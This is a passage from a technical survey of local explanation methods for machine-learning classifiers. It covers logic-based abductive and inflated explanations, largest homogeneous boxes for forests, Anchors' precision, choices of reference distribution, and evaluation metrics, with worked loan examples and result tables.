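0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5, x1 + x2 > 1

No pair of numbers satisfies all three, so the model approves everyone in the square. For the box that MaxBox found from eight points, with limits of 0.65 and 0.60, the solver would return an input that the model refuses, such as (0.6, 0.5).

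Larger models need longer lists. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes the translation for boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then condition, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree outputs 1". Another condition adds up the outputs, and the sign of the total gives the class.

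In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) translate neural networks with ReLU units into a form that a solver can handle. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and a yes-or-no variable for each unit records which case applies. Their largest network has 34 such units, which gives about 17 billion combinations, but a solver can usually rule out most of them without checking each one.

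Checking whether fixing certain feature values guarantees a prediction is easy for a linear model but can be very slow for others. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that this problem is co-NP-complete in general, so an algorithm that is fast for every model is unlikely to exist.

### Removing features, then widening the rest

Most logic-based methods start from an abductive explanation, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. To find such a set, the method fixes every feature at the instance's value and then frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. If the solver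 finds one, the method fixes that feature again before moving to the next.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10. The score is the higher of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B, and 9 or more earns an A. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a score of 8 and a B.

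- Freeing the quiz mark allows a score of 9.5, an A, so the quiz stays fixed.
- The exam mark is already at its maximum, and the project keeps the score at 8 even if the exam mark falls to 0. The exam becomes free.
- With homework free as well, the score can rise only to 8.5, so homework stays free.
- Freeing the project mark allows a 10, so the project stays fixed.

The explanation that a quiz mark of exactly 5 and a project mark of exactly 8 guarantee a B is correct but applies to very few students. Izza and colleagues therefore "inflate" it by widening each fixed value into an interval. In steps of 0.2, the quiz mark can rise to 6.6 before a counterexample appears, and it can fall to 0. The project mark can then range from 7 to 8.8. For a categorical feature, the method tries adding each other category in turn.

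The resulting box is maximal, up to the step size. When the method stops widening a feature, a counterexample lies just beyond the edge, and widening other features afterwards can't remove it.

Which maximal box the method finds depends on the order in which it widens the features. For the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3), both features are necessary. If the method widens the requested sum first, the sum can rise to 0.7 while the debt is fixed at 0.3. The debt then can't rise, and the box has an area of 0.21. If the method widens the debt first, the debt reaches 0.8, the sum stays at 0.2, and the area is 0.16. Neither order produces the largest box, the square, which has an area of 0.25.

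Removing features first can also make the box smaller. Suppose the model approved everyone with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2. The explanation then wouldn't need the same applicant's debt, because she would be approved even with a debt of 1. But if the debt can take any value, the other feature can't exceed 0.2, so the box has an area of 0.2. A square with side 0.6 would have an area of 0.36 but restrict both features. The method would still return the smaller box, because it restricts only one.

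Izza and colleagues tested inflation on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. Finding and inflating an explanation took 7 seconds on average. The slowest dataset averaged 144 seconds, less than one of which was spent finding the abductive explanation. The explanations were often long, restricting about 12 of 21 features on the German credit data and about 36 of 60 on a sonar dataset. This is partly because the explanations must hold without exception, so a feature has to stay if removing it would allow even one possible input to change the prediction.

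### The largest box for a forest

In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) look for the largest homogeneous box itself. This is possible because a forest compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds. The prediction can't change while each feature stays between the same two neighbouring thresholds, so the input space divides into a finite number of cells.

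The objective is to maximise

Σ log( share of feature j's range that lies in the box )

which gives the same ranking as volume. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, a form that optimisation software handles well. The user can replace the share of the range with the share of training data in the interval. However, the product of those shares equals the box's coverage only if the features are independent. If two features always have the same value and the box includes the lower half of each, the product is 25%, although the box contains 50% of the data.

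The algorithm alternates between two solvers. One finds the largest box that contains the instance and excludes every counterexample found so far. The other searches that box for a new counterexample. If it finds one, the next box must leave out the counterexample's value on at least one feature.

Suppose a forest imitates the loan model with thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on each feature, and approves a cell only if the loan model approves all of it. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.3), a run might look like this:

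| Proposed box | Size | Counterexample (sum, debt) | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sum, any debt | 1 | 0.45, 0.70 | sum below 0.25 or debt below 0.5 |
| any sum, debt below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70, 0.45 | sum below 0.5 |
| sum below 0.25, any debt | 0.25 | 0.20, 0.90 | debt below 0.75 |
| sum below 0.5, debt below 0.5 | 0.25 | none | finished |

The last box proposed must be the largest homogeneous box, because every homogeneous box excludes all the counterexamples and each proposal is the largest box that excludes those found so far. MaxBox solves the same problem for a fixed sample, whereas here the solver adds counterexamples until it finds no more.

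In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and thresholds. Izza and colleagues ran the algorithm on 12 numeric datasets, explaining 25 predictions in each with a limit of 15 minutes per prediction. The table shows the random forest results for six of these datasets. Coverage here is the fraction of the input space's volume that the box fills.

| Dataset | Features | Coverage, inflated | Coverage, largest | Rounds | Seconds, inflated | Seconds, largest |
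|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Banknote | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 8 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Bupa | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 19 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 63 | 0.2 | 97 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 141 | 0.3 | 196 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 2.6% | 8.9% | 7 | 0.4 | 2 |

On half of the 12 datasets, the largest boxes had at least twice the average coverage of the inflated ones. For single predictions, the ratio reached 6,350 on one dataset. The largest box can also restrict more features. On a lupus dataset, the average number of restricted features rose from 1.4 to 1.8, while coverage rose from 20% to 27%.

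The algorithm finished all 300 runs with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but ran out of time on 34 with a general-purpose logic solver. The logic solver failed on 68 runs with a simpler encoding that used one variable for every possible interval instead of describing a box by its edges.

The thyroid result shows that the search can be fast even with many features, but Izza and colleagues tried no more than 21. Within that range, their boxes could be used to check query-only methods. A researcher could hide a forest's internals from MaxBox, PRIM or MAIRE and compare each method's box with the true optimum. The comparison would reveal any points in the box where the prediction differs and any volume that the search had missed.

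### Finding an edge in one step

Small steps make inflation slow because each needs another solver call, but large steps can overshoot and leave the interval too narrow. The Onestep method of Rocha Filho and colleagues avoids steps by using an optimiser to find the lowest value above the instance's own at which some input in the box would get a different prediction. It places the upper edge just below that value and finds the lower edge with a similar calculation.

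Onestep still depends on the order of expansion, because the first feature takes all the room it can get. Twostep leaves some for the others. In a first pass it finds each feature's limits as Onestep does, but moves the edges only part of the way there, for example half. A second pass then extends them as far as possible. With the halfway setting, the loan applicant gets these boxes:

| Widened first | Onestep limits (sum, debt) | Area | Twostep limits (sum, debt) | Area |
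|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.244 |
| debt | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.219 |

Twostep comes close to the square's area of 0.25 if it starts with the sum. The order still matters, though less than before.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets with linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and with small neural networks. They counted how many rows of the dataset fell inside each box, including the instance itself. These are some of the results for neural networks, with Twostep moving a quarter of the way in its first pass:

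| Dataset | Features | Rows covered, Onestep | Rows covered, Twostep | Seconds, Onestep | Seconds, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass | 9 | 1.46 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

The paper's headline coverage gain of up to 72.6% comes from the glass data, where it amounts to about one extra row out of 214 and computing time rose by 56%. The gain on the banknote data is smaller in percentage terms but adds eight rows. Results for support vector machines were similar, with gains of up to 42% on the banknote data and a loss of about 1% on one other dataset. Computing time rose most, by 156%, on the ionosphere data with a different setting, but still averaged under five seconds.

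On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the neural networks' boxes contained almost no data points besides the instance being explained, whichever method produced them. The proof is just as strong for these boxes, but it covers mostly hypothetical inputs, so a bank could hardly ever reuse one customer's explanation for another.

The proof also covers only the predicted class, so an explanation for a confident prediction can include inputs on which the model is close to undecided, as Chagas and colleagues point out. They compute the lowest confidence that an explanation guarantees, and find that it is often much lower than the model's confidence on the instance being explained. Their method keeps enough extra features in the explanation to raise the guarantee to a level the user chooses. In their tests on boosted trees, this made explanations only slightly longer. This minimum confidence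 plays the same role as a closeness interval does for a model that returns a number.

### How often do anchors have exceptions?

A solver can also test rules that another method has found. A single counterexample proves that an anchor, which is based on random samples, doesn't guarantee the prediction. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva studied how to validate and repair such heuristic explanations, and later papers on logic-based methods cite their work as evidence that the explanations can be wrong.

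Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, counted failures without a solver. They trained random forests on 35 datasets, ran Anchors on ten instances from each, and checked the rules against up to 10,000 rows of training data. Of the 322 rules they could evaluate, 256 (80%) covered at least one row with a different prediction. An exact solver would find at least as many failing rules, since every such row is a counterexample, and might find more by also checking inputs that aren't in the data.

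But Anchors allows exceptions. It guarantees, with high confidence, only that a rule's precision is at least 95% under the method's own perturbation distribution. In the same experiment, average precision was 97%, even though the training rows follow a different distribution. A rule can have high precision and still count as a failure, because one exception among 1,000 covered rows is enough. Allowing exceptions also let the rules cover more rows. On average, an anchor covered 26% of the rows with the instance's class, while rules with no exceptions in the sample covered between 5% and 13%.

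The 80% figure is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who presents an anchor as a guarantee, but not of the claim made for the algorithm. Testing that claim would require counting the rules with a precision below 95% under the perturbation distribution, and the average of 97% doesn't show how many there are.

Logic-based methods can also prove that an explanation holds for, say, 95% of inputs rather than all of them, but this is harder to compute. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, whereas checking a claim about 95% of them requires the solver to work out how many exceptions there are. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) notes that finding the lowest-error rule of limited length is NP-hard even when the model is a single decision tree whose structure is known. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) say that computing such probabilistic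 explanations exactly is unrealistic in most cases, and they propose approximations.

### Proof without internals

Some researchers apply the same logic to a table of recorded predictions, which requires no access to the model. A set of features is then sufficient if every input *in the table* that shares the instance's values on those features has the same prediction. Cooper and Amgoud proposed explanations of this kind, and Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez give a faster algorithm in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025).

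For each row with a different prediction, the algorithm lists the features on which the row differs from the instance. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every list, because otherwise one of these rows would match the instance on all the fixed features. The algorithm starts with every feature and drops each one in turn, unless dropping it would leave a list with none of its features in the set. This takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, but finding the *smallest* sufficient set is NP-hard.

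One of their examples has four yes-or-no features, so there are 16 possible inputs, and the table contains seven of them. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1) with prediction 1. Four rows have prediction 0:

| Row | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

Feature 1 appears in every list, so fixing it is enough. Fixing features 2 and 4 together is also enough. When the other nine inputs are added, the explanation with features 2 and 4 still holds, but the one with feature 1 fails because the model gives prediction 0 to (1, 0, 0, 1). Both explanations fit the seven rows equally well, so those rows alone could not show which one would hold for the other inputs.

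The certificate therefore guarantees only that no row in the table contradicts the explanation. It doesn't limit the number of exceptions elsewhere or give a probability, which is why Marques-Silva and colleagues call these explanations optimistic. Adding rows to the table can mean an explanation needs more features, but it never makes a required feature unnecessary. Statements about what *would* change the prediction are safer, because each rests on a recorded input whose prediction did change.

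Cooper and Amgoud prove that working from a sample greatly reduces the computation needed to find explanations, but loses a desirable property, a kind of coherence among all the explanations the method may return.

Marques-Silva and colleagues ran experiments on 30 datasets with up to 250 features, some with more than a million rows. Finding a smallest explanation took at most 67 seconds, once the lists were reduced to those that contain no shorter list. That preparation took under 250 seconds for most datasets but almost nine hours for the slowest.

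Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues add a rule of thumb for keeping explanations short, which favours features that rule out many rows at once. Their method, CovAXp, gave these averages in the experiment with the 322 anchors:

| Method | Conditions | Rows of the same class covered | Precision in the table | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 26% | 0.97 | 62 |
| 2025 algorithm | 3.44 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
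| CovAXp | 2.48 | 13% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Smallest explanation | 2.36 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.36 |

The perfect precision follows from the definition, because the researchers measured it on the same rows that had produced the explanations. Anchors drew its own samples, and the researchers then tested it on rows it hadn't used. A fair comparison would test all four methods on new inputs, where short rules that fit one table perfectly may well have exceptions. Anyone who can still query the model can test a finished rule, like any other region, on new inputs that satisfy it.

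## Which inputs should count when a region is measured?

Anyone who tests a finished region on new inputs has to choose a reference distribution to draw them from. Precision and coverage are both proportions measured over that distribution, so two testers who choose different distributions can get very different values for the same box.

### One box, several populations

The largest box for the two-input loan model at 95% precision is the square with side 0.594. This precision is calculated as if every combination of requested sum and debt were equally likely, but real applicants may follow a pattern. Perhaps people with larger debts also ask for larger loans, and applicants are spread evenly along the line x1 = x2. Or perhaps people with larger debts ask for smaller loans, and everyone's two values add up to 0.9.

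| Applicants | Precision, side 0.594 | Coverage, side 0.594 | Precision, side 0.5 | Coverage, side 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all combinations equally likely | 95% | 35% | 100% | 25% |
| evenly on x1 = x2 | 84% | 59% | 100% | 50% |
| evenly on x1 + x2 = 0.9 | 100% | 32% | 100% | 11% |

The line x1 = x2 enters the refused corner of the larger square, and the model refuses everyone on that line between 0.5 and 0.594. The line x1 + x2 = 0.9 never reaches that corner. If everyone's values added up to 1.1 instead, the larger square would contain only refused applicants, so its precision would be 0.

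The smaller square contains no refused inputs, so its precision is 100% regardless of who applies. Sufficient sets of features work the same way. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines them relative to a chosen distribution, but if the required probability is 1 and the distribution covers every input, this definition is equivalent to the logical one, which needs no distribution.

Even for homogeneous boxes, the distribution of inputs affects both coverage and which box is largest. When all combinations are equally likely, the square with side 0.5 covers more applicants than any other maximal box. When everyone's values add up to 0.9, each maximal box covers 11% of applicants, so coverage gives no reason to prefer the square.

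### Where the methods get their inputs

On tabular data, Anchors holds the features in the rule fixed and takes the others from a single row of the data, so those values fit one another but may not fit the fixed ones. Suppose applicants lie on the line x1 = x2 and a rule requires only that the requested sum be at most 0.594. The model approves 84% of the real applicants who meet this rule, but Anchors would pair each requested sum with a debt from an unrelated row and estimate 70%. Dandl and colleagues describe the sampling as permuting the data column by column, which would also break the links among the features outside the rule.

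MAIRE counts training points, which are real inputs but may leave large gaps in the input space. If all the training points lie on x1 + x2 = 0.9, the model approves every one of them, so the largest box with perfect precision on those points is the whole unit square, even though the model refuses half of it.

Havasi and colleagues draw points uniformly from the box, which requires no knowledge of how the data arose. This method counts every part of the box equally, including parts where no applicant will ever fall. Yet they also cite their boxes' greater coverage of the data as an advantage, which suggests that volume is partly a proxy for coverage.

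A distribution can also put too little weight near the instance. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple surrogates around 50 points on the decision boundary of a small neural network with two inputs. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 near the explained point but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The test inputs came from a bell-shaped distribution around each point, and only about 4% of it lies in the region that Burger counts as near, so a poor fit there hardly affects the overall average. Similarly, a box can have high precision even if the model's prediction often changes close to the applicant.

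### Combinations that nobody has

A box permits every combination of the values it lists. The 22-year-old car buyer's box allows ages from 19 to 22 and jobs up to "highly skilled", so it includes highly skilled 19-year-olds, though the bank may never have seen one.

The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose each of nine features can be low, medium or high, and all nine always have the same level. Only three combinations then occur in real life, but a box that allows every value contains 19,683. A point drawn uniformly from that box would almost never describe a possible person.

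Burger separates unlikely inputs from impossible ones. In one experiment, Burger added random noise to five numeric features, including capital gains and losses, for 250 people from the Adult dataset. About 73% of the resulting inputs broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features broke constraints about as often (73.2%, against 72.9% for independent noise).

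This probably happens because most people in the dataset have no capital gains or losses, so symmetric noise makes each of the two values negative about half the time. At least one is then negative in about three quarters of cases. Boxes that stay within each feature's range in the data exclude these negative values, but they can still contain impossible combinations, such as an unmarried husband.

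Impossible inputs harm logic-based methods most, because a single counterexample is enough to shrink a box. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of these methods, acknowledges the criticism and points to inferring constraints on the inputs and respecting them when computing explanations as a remedy. If one constraint is that husbands are married, the solver can't use an unmarried husband as a counterexample, so the box can be larger.

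Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring constraints can also greatly increase the number of redundant abductive explanations. They compare explanations by the set of instances each one covers and discard the redundant ones.

### The model or the data?

Researchers have debated impossible inputs most fully for Shapley values, a feature attribution method borrowed from game theory. To score a feature, the method compares the model's average output when the feature's value is known with the average when it isn't. Computing these averages requires filling in values for the unknown features. The interventional approach draws them without regard to the known values, while the observational approach draws them from their distribution conditional on the known values.

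Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the main objection to each approach. The interventional approach queries the model on "impossible data points", and the observational approach can give credit to features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational approach still gave it importance because it is correlated with the inputs.

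*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls the use of observational distributions a misconception and argues for the interventional approach on causal grounds. Sarpong and Commey say that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, objecting that the interventional approach evaluates the model where there are no data and gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

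Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they tried to lower the predicted risk of people with Lending Club loans by setting one feature after another to its average, starting with the highest-scoring feature. Risk fell much more when they used the interventional scores. In the second, they looked for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug, and found more of them with the observational scores.

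The loan experiment favours interventional scores by design, because it changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, which is the kind of change those scores measure. In practice, an applicant who pays off a debt may also change her savings. But the gene experiment shows that a researcher who cares more about the world than about one particular model has reason to prefer scores that account for how features vary together in the data.

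The same choice arises for regions. Suppose each loan application also lists the total of the requested sum and the debt, but the model ignores this column. Among applications that can occur, the rule "the total is at most 1" has 100% precision and covers everyone the model approves. If all combinations of sum and debt are equally likely, that is half of all applicants, twice as many as the square with side 0.5 covers. But if the total may vary independently of the other two columns, the rule has no effect on the prediction and its precision is 50%.

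For the applicant, the rule about the total is true, short and useful. It would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which columns the model uses. Dandl and colleagues prove that a maximal box never restricts an unused feature, but this holds only because they count impossible inputs too. An auditor might want both answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can depend on a sensitive feature through correlated features, even when its developers left the sensitive one out, and that the observational approach can help detect this.

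There are also practical arguments for excluding unusual inputs and for including them. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, note that the usual guarantees of machine learning don't extend to inputs unlike the training data, and that a deceptive model can exploit unrealistic queries to fool an explanation method. However, a combination of values that was rare in past data may become common next year, or someone may submit it on purpose, and a region based only on past applicants doesn't show what the model would do with it.

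### Learning which values go together

Measuring a region by the distribution of the data requires drawing realistic values for the free features. In a table with many columns, few or no rows may match the instance on the fixed features. Wang and colleagues therefore learn a probabilistic circuit, a model of the data that can quickly calculate the probability of any partial set of feature values and fill in the rest.

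One approach looks for a small set of the instance's feature values that keeps the prediction the same for realistic inputs. The natural measure is the same-decision probability, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very simple models of the data. The approach therefore uses the expected prediction, which is the model's average output over all realistic ways of filling in the features outside the set. For decision forests, a probabilistic circuit makes this fast to calculate.

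A high expected prediction also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. Suppose the model approves an input when its output is at least T, and the output can't exceed U while the chosen features are fixed. Inputs with an unchanged prediction then contribute at most U to the average, and the others contribute less than T, so

same-decision probability > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T)

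With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the prediction stays the same for more than 80% of realistic inputs. Like Anchors, the method uses a beam search to look for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction. If several sets tie, it chooses the one whose values are most common in the data.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on decision forests. One forest distinguished handwritten threes from fives, and another predicted income from 11 features of the Adult dataset. They measured precision on inputs drawn from the learned model of the data.

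| Explanation | Precision, digits | Precision, income | Features used, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, threshold 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Probabilistic, about the same size as the anchor | 0.86 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Probabilistic, 10 pixels | 0.99 | – | – |
| Logical (no exceptions) | – | 1.00 | 4.3 |

Anchors scored 0.66 on the digits, far short of its target, and Wang and colleagues call it overconfident. The score shows how far the distribution of test inputs can be from that of Anchors' own perturbations when features depend on one another as strongly as neighbouring pixels do. It doesn't prove that Anchors miscalculated, because the test inputs didn't come from those perturbations. On the income data, resampled rows worked well and the learned model brought no improvement.

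The comparison also favours the probabilistic method because the same learned model both chose its explanations and measured their precision. If that model is wrong, both the explanation and its measured precision are wrong. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) objects more generally that observational methods inherit the errors of whatever they use to estimate the data's distribution.

### Replacing words and covering pictures

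Text and images have no columns to resample, so a method has to generate the altered inputs another way. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words in the rule and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, preferring words with similar meanings. The results are grammatical, though often odd. For images, they divide the picture into segments called superpixels, keep those in the rule and cover the rest with another picture.

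The researchers rightly call the image distribution "quite unrealistic". One model still recognised a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. Even so, these pictures showed that legs, for example, were not essential to the prediction. The researchers add that such perturbations can't be used to compare explanations of different images.

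A system that answers questions about pictures gives an even better reason to count strange inputs. Asked what animal a picture featured, it answered "dog", and the rule explaining that answer was that the question contained the word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask that, but the result shows how little the system's answer depended on the question.

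The default version of Anchors for text works more crudely than the published one. According to *A Sea of Words*, it in effect tosses a coin for each word outside the rule to decide whether to replace it with a placeholder for an unknown word. The resulting sentences are often meaningless and can mislead a classifier. Users can have a language model fill in the gaps instead. For text, MAIRE randomly flips entries in a list of which words are present, so its samples can also gain words that the original didn't contain.

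### Why the shortest rule wins

When each word survives with probability 1/2, maximising a rule's coverage amounts to minimising its length. A rule with one word applies to half of the altered copies, a rule with two words to a quarter, and a rule with k words to 1/2^k, whichever words they are. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, therefore describe the two goals as equivalent under this sampling.

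More real reviews contain "good" than "exquisite", so a rule that requires "good" applies to more of them. In one example from *A Sea of Words*, the rule for a restaurant review consists of the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". It applies to 12% of the reviews in the dataset but would apply to only 6.25% of the altered copies.

Choosing the shortest rule can hide part of what a model does. Lopardo and Garreau compared a classifier that accepts only reviews containing "good" with another that accepts reviews containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review containing all three words, Anchors explains both classifiers' decisions with the word "good" alone.

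### How "very" disappears

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau analyse the method mathematically using a version that checks every possible rule. Among the rules with a precision of at least 95%, this version picks the shortest and breaks ties by choosing the most precise. The classifiers they study weigh words by how often they occur and ignore word order, so replacing a word with the placeholder is the same as deleting it.

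Their most surprising result concerns a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the rule contains both words, as it should. Now suppose the review repeats "very" m times. A copy loses every "very" with probability 1/2^m, so the rule "good" alone has a precision of

1 − 1/2^m

With four repetitions this is 93.75%, and the rule still needs "very". With five it is 96.9%, so "good" is enough and the explanation omits "very". In 100 runs on each version of the review, the default software usually behaved this way.

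The classifier requires "very" in both cases, and the word looks unnecessary only because of the sampling. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. If Anchors did the same, "good" alone would have a precision of 50% no matter how often "very" appeared.

For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, the theory is more reassuring. Under coin tosses, the total score is a sum of many independent terms and so roughly follows a bell curve. Keeping a word raises the average score by half of that word's contribution. The best rule therefore starts with the words that have the highest value of

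coefficient × inverse document frequency

and adds more until the precision is high enough. The inverse document frequency is larger for words that occur in fewer documents. Words that count against the prediction never appear in the rule.

The proof relies on an approximation with a weak accuracy guarantee. Even in the best case, the error bound is 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of different words, so a document would need more than 20,000 different words to bring the bound below 0.05. However, the researchers report that the approximation fits well for much shorter texts.

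They also compared the software's rules with the predicted words on three sets of reviews. The similarity score is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Reviews explained | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| model's confidence below 75% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.35 means only about half of the words match, although *A Sea of Words* treats these results as confirmation. When the model is confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random instead of taking the most precise one. The theory is therefore more reliable when the model's decision is close.

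The random choice and the sampling error can also cause the default software to include a word in the rule even though the classifier ignores it. The exhaustive version guarantees that this never happens.

For neural networks, the researchers had no proof, so they replaced each word's coefficient with the slope of the network's output with respect to that word. Similarity scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive predictions, and from 0.68 to 0.83 where the network's confidence was below 75%. Someone with access to the network's internals could therefore often predict the rule from these slopes without running the search.

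## How do the methods compare in tests?

A user choosing between these methods needs to know which gives the widest region at a given precision, and how many queries it takes. Several papers compare the methods, but they use different scores, precision requirements and test inputs.

### Scores that reward poor regions

Precision and coverage conflict, and a useless region can score perfectly on either one. Dandl and colleagues therefore add a third score, the maximality rate, the share of a method's boxes that are maximal. The table shows all three scores for the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3).

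| Region | Precision | Coverage | Meets the maximality formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum 0.19–0.21, debt 0.29–0.31 | 100% | 0.04% | no |
| sum up to 0.2, debt up to 0.8 | 100% | 16% | yes |
| both up to 0.49 | 100% | 24% | no |
| both up to 0.594 | 95% | 35% | yes |
| the whole input space | 50% | 100% | yes |

The square with side 0.49 fails the maximality test although it is only 4% smaller than the largest homogeneous box, while a much smaller box passes. The last two regions pass because, under Dandl and colleagues' formula, a box is maximal if no extension of it has a precision of 1. An impure box always meets this condition, since extending it cannot remove the points that make it impure. A high maximality rate is therefore informative only if precision is also high.

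A benchmark can check maximality only on a finite set of points. A box fails this check if it could grow to include another of those points without also including one whose prediction differs. With more points, the benchmark is more likely to find one that the box could grow to include, so the same box can pass on 200 points and fail on 1,000.

Robustness measures how closely a method's boxes agree when it is rerun on the same instance and sample. Dandl and colleagues divide the number of evaluation points in both boxes by the number in at least one of them, and take the lowest value over all reruns as the score. In the loan model, the square with side 0.5 and the box with limits of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.83. The maximal boxes with limits of 0.2 and 0.8, and of 0.7 and 0.3, would score 0.19. A method that makes no random choices scores 1, even if a different sample would have produced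 a very different box.

The number of queries is easier to interpret, but it matters only in relation to the result. A method that returned only the instance itself would need no queries and have perfect precision and robustness.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Other measures apply to explanations of any kind. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two of them. Write e(x) for the explanation of instance x, and draw z from the inputs the model will meet in practice:

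consistency = P( f(z) = f(x), given that e(z) = e(x) )

sufficiency = P( f(z) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to z )

Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. Consistency is measured on the other photographs with that same explanation. Sufficiency is measured on every photograph containing a zebra, including those whose labels have a different explanation, such as a baobab tree. Averaging over all instances gives a score for the whole method.

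For a rule or a box, sufficiency is the same as precision. Consistency is useful when many instances share a rule, as in a leaf of a surrogate tree, where it equals sufficiency. It is nearly useless for boxes fitted to one person at a time, because hardly anyone else gets the same box.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors with two precision thresholds on an example from the Adult dataset, a 38-year-old farm or fishery worker for whom the model predicts low income.

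| Threshold | Test records with the same rule | Consistency | Test records the rule applies to | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,364 | 1.00 | 7,438 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 53 | 1.00 | 1,690 | 0.98 |

The stricter threshold raised sufficiency by three percentage points but cut the number of records covered by more than three quarters. Consistency was perfect at both thresholds, so it did not reflect either change.

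Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the scores by comparing each input in a sample with the others that share its explanation or satisfy it. An input with no such matches counts as 0. On film reviews, a method that highlighted every word therefore scored 0, although its true score was 1. Anchors scored 0.61 for sufficiency, far below its usual threshold of 0.95, but part of the gap comes from anchors that applied to no other review in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input has its own explanation, no finite sample can reliably distinguish a perfect method from one that scores 0.5. For sufficiency, someone who can query the model avoids this problem by drawing new inputs from inside the explanation's region.

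The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into a group of mostly low earners and a group with many more high earners. Anchors was the most consistent of four explanation methods in the first group, with a score of 0.93. A method based on Shapley values was the most consistent in the second, with 0.89.

### Four box methods on 120 predictions

Dandl and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of boxes around an instance. They used six public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, tic-tac-toe positions and air pollution, with 7 to 18 features and 315 to 1,473 rows. For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic model, a small neural network and a random forest. A fourth model, built from a decision tree, returned 1 for inputs in the same leaf as the instance and 0 for others, so the correct box was that leaf.

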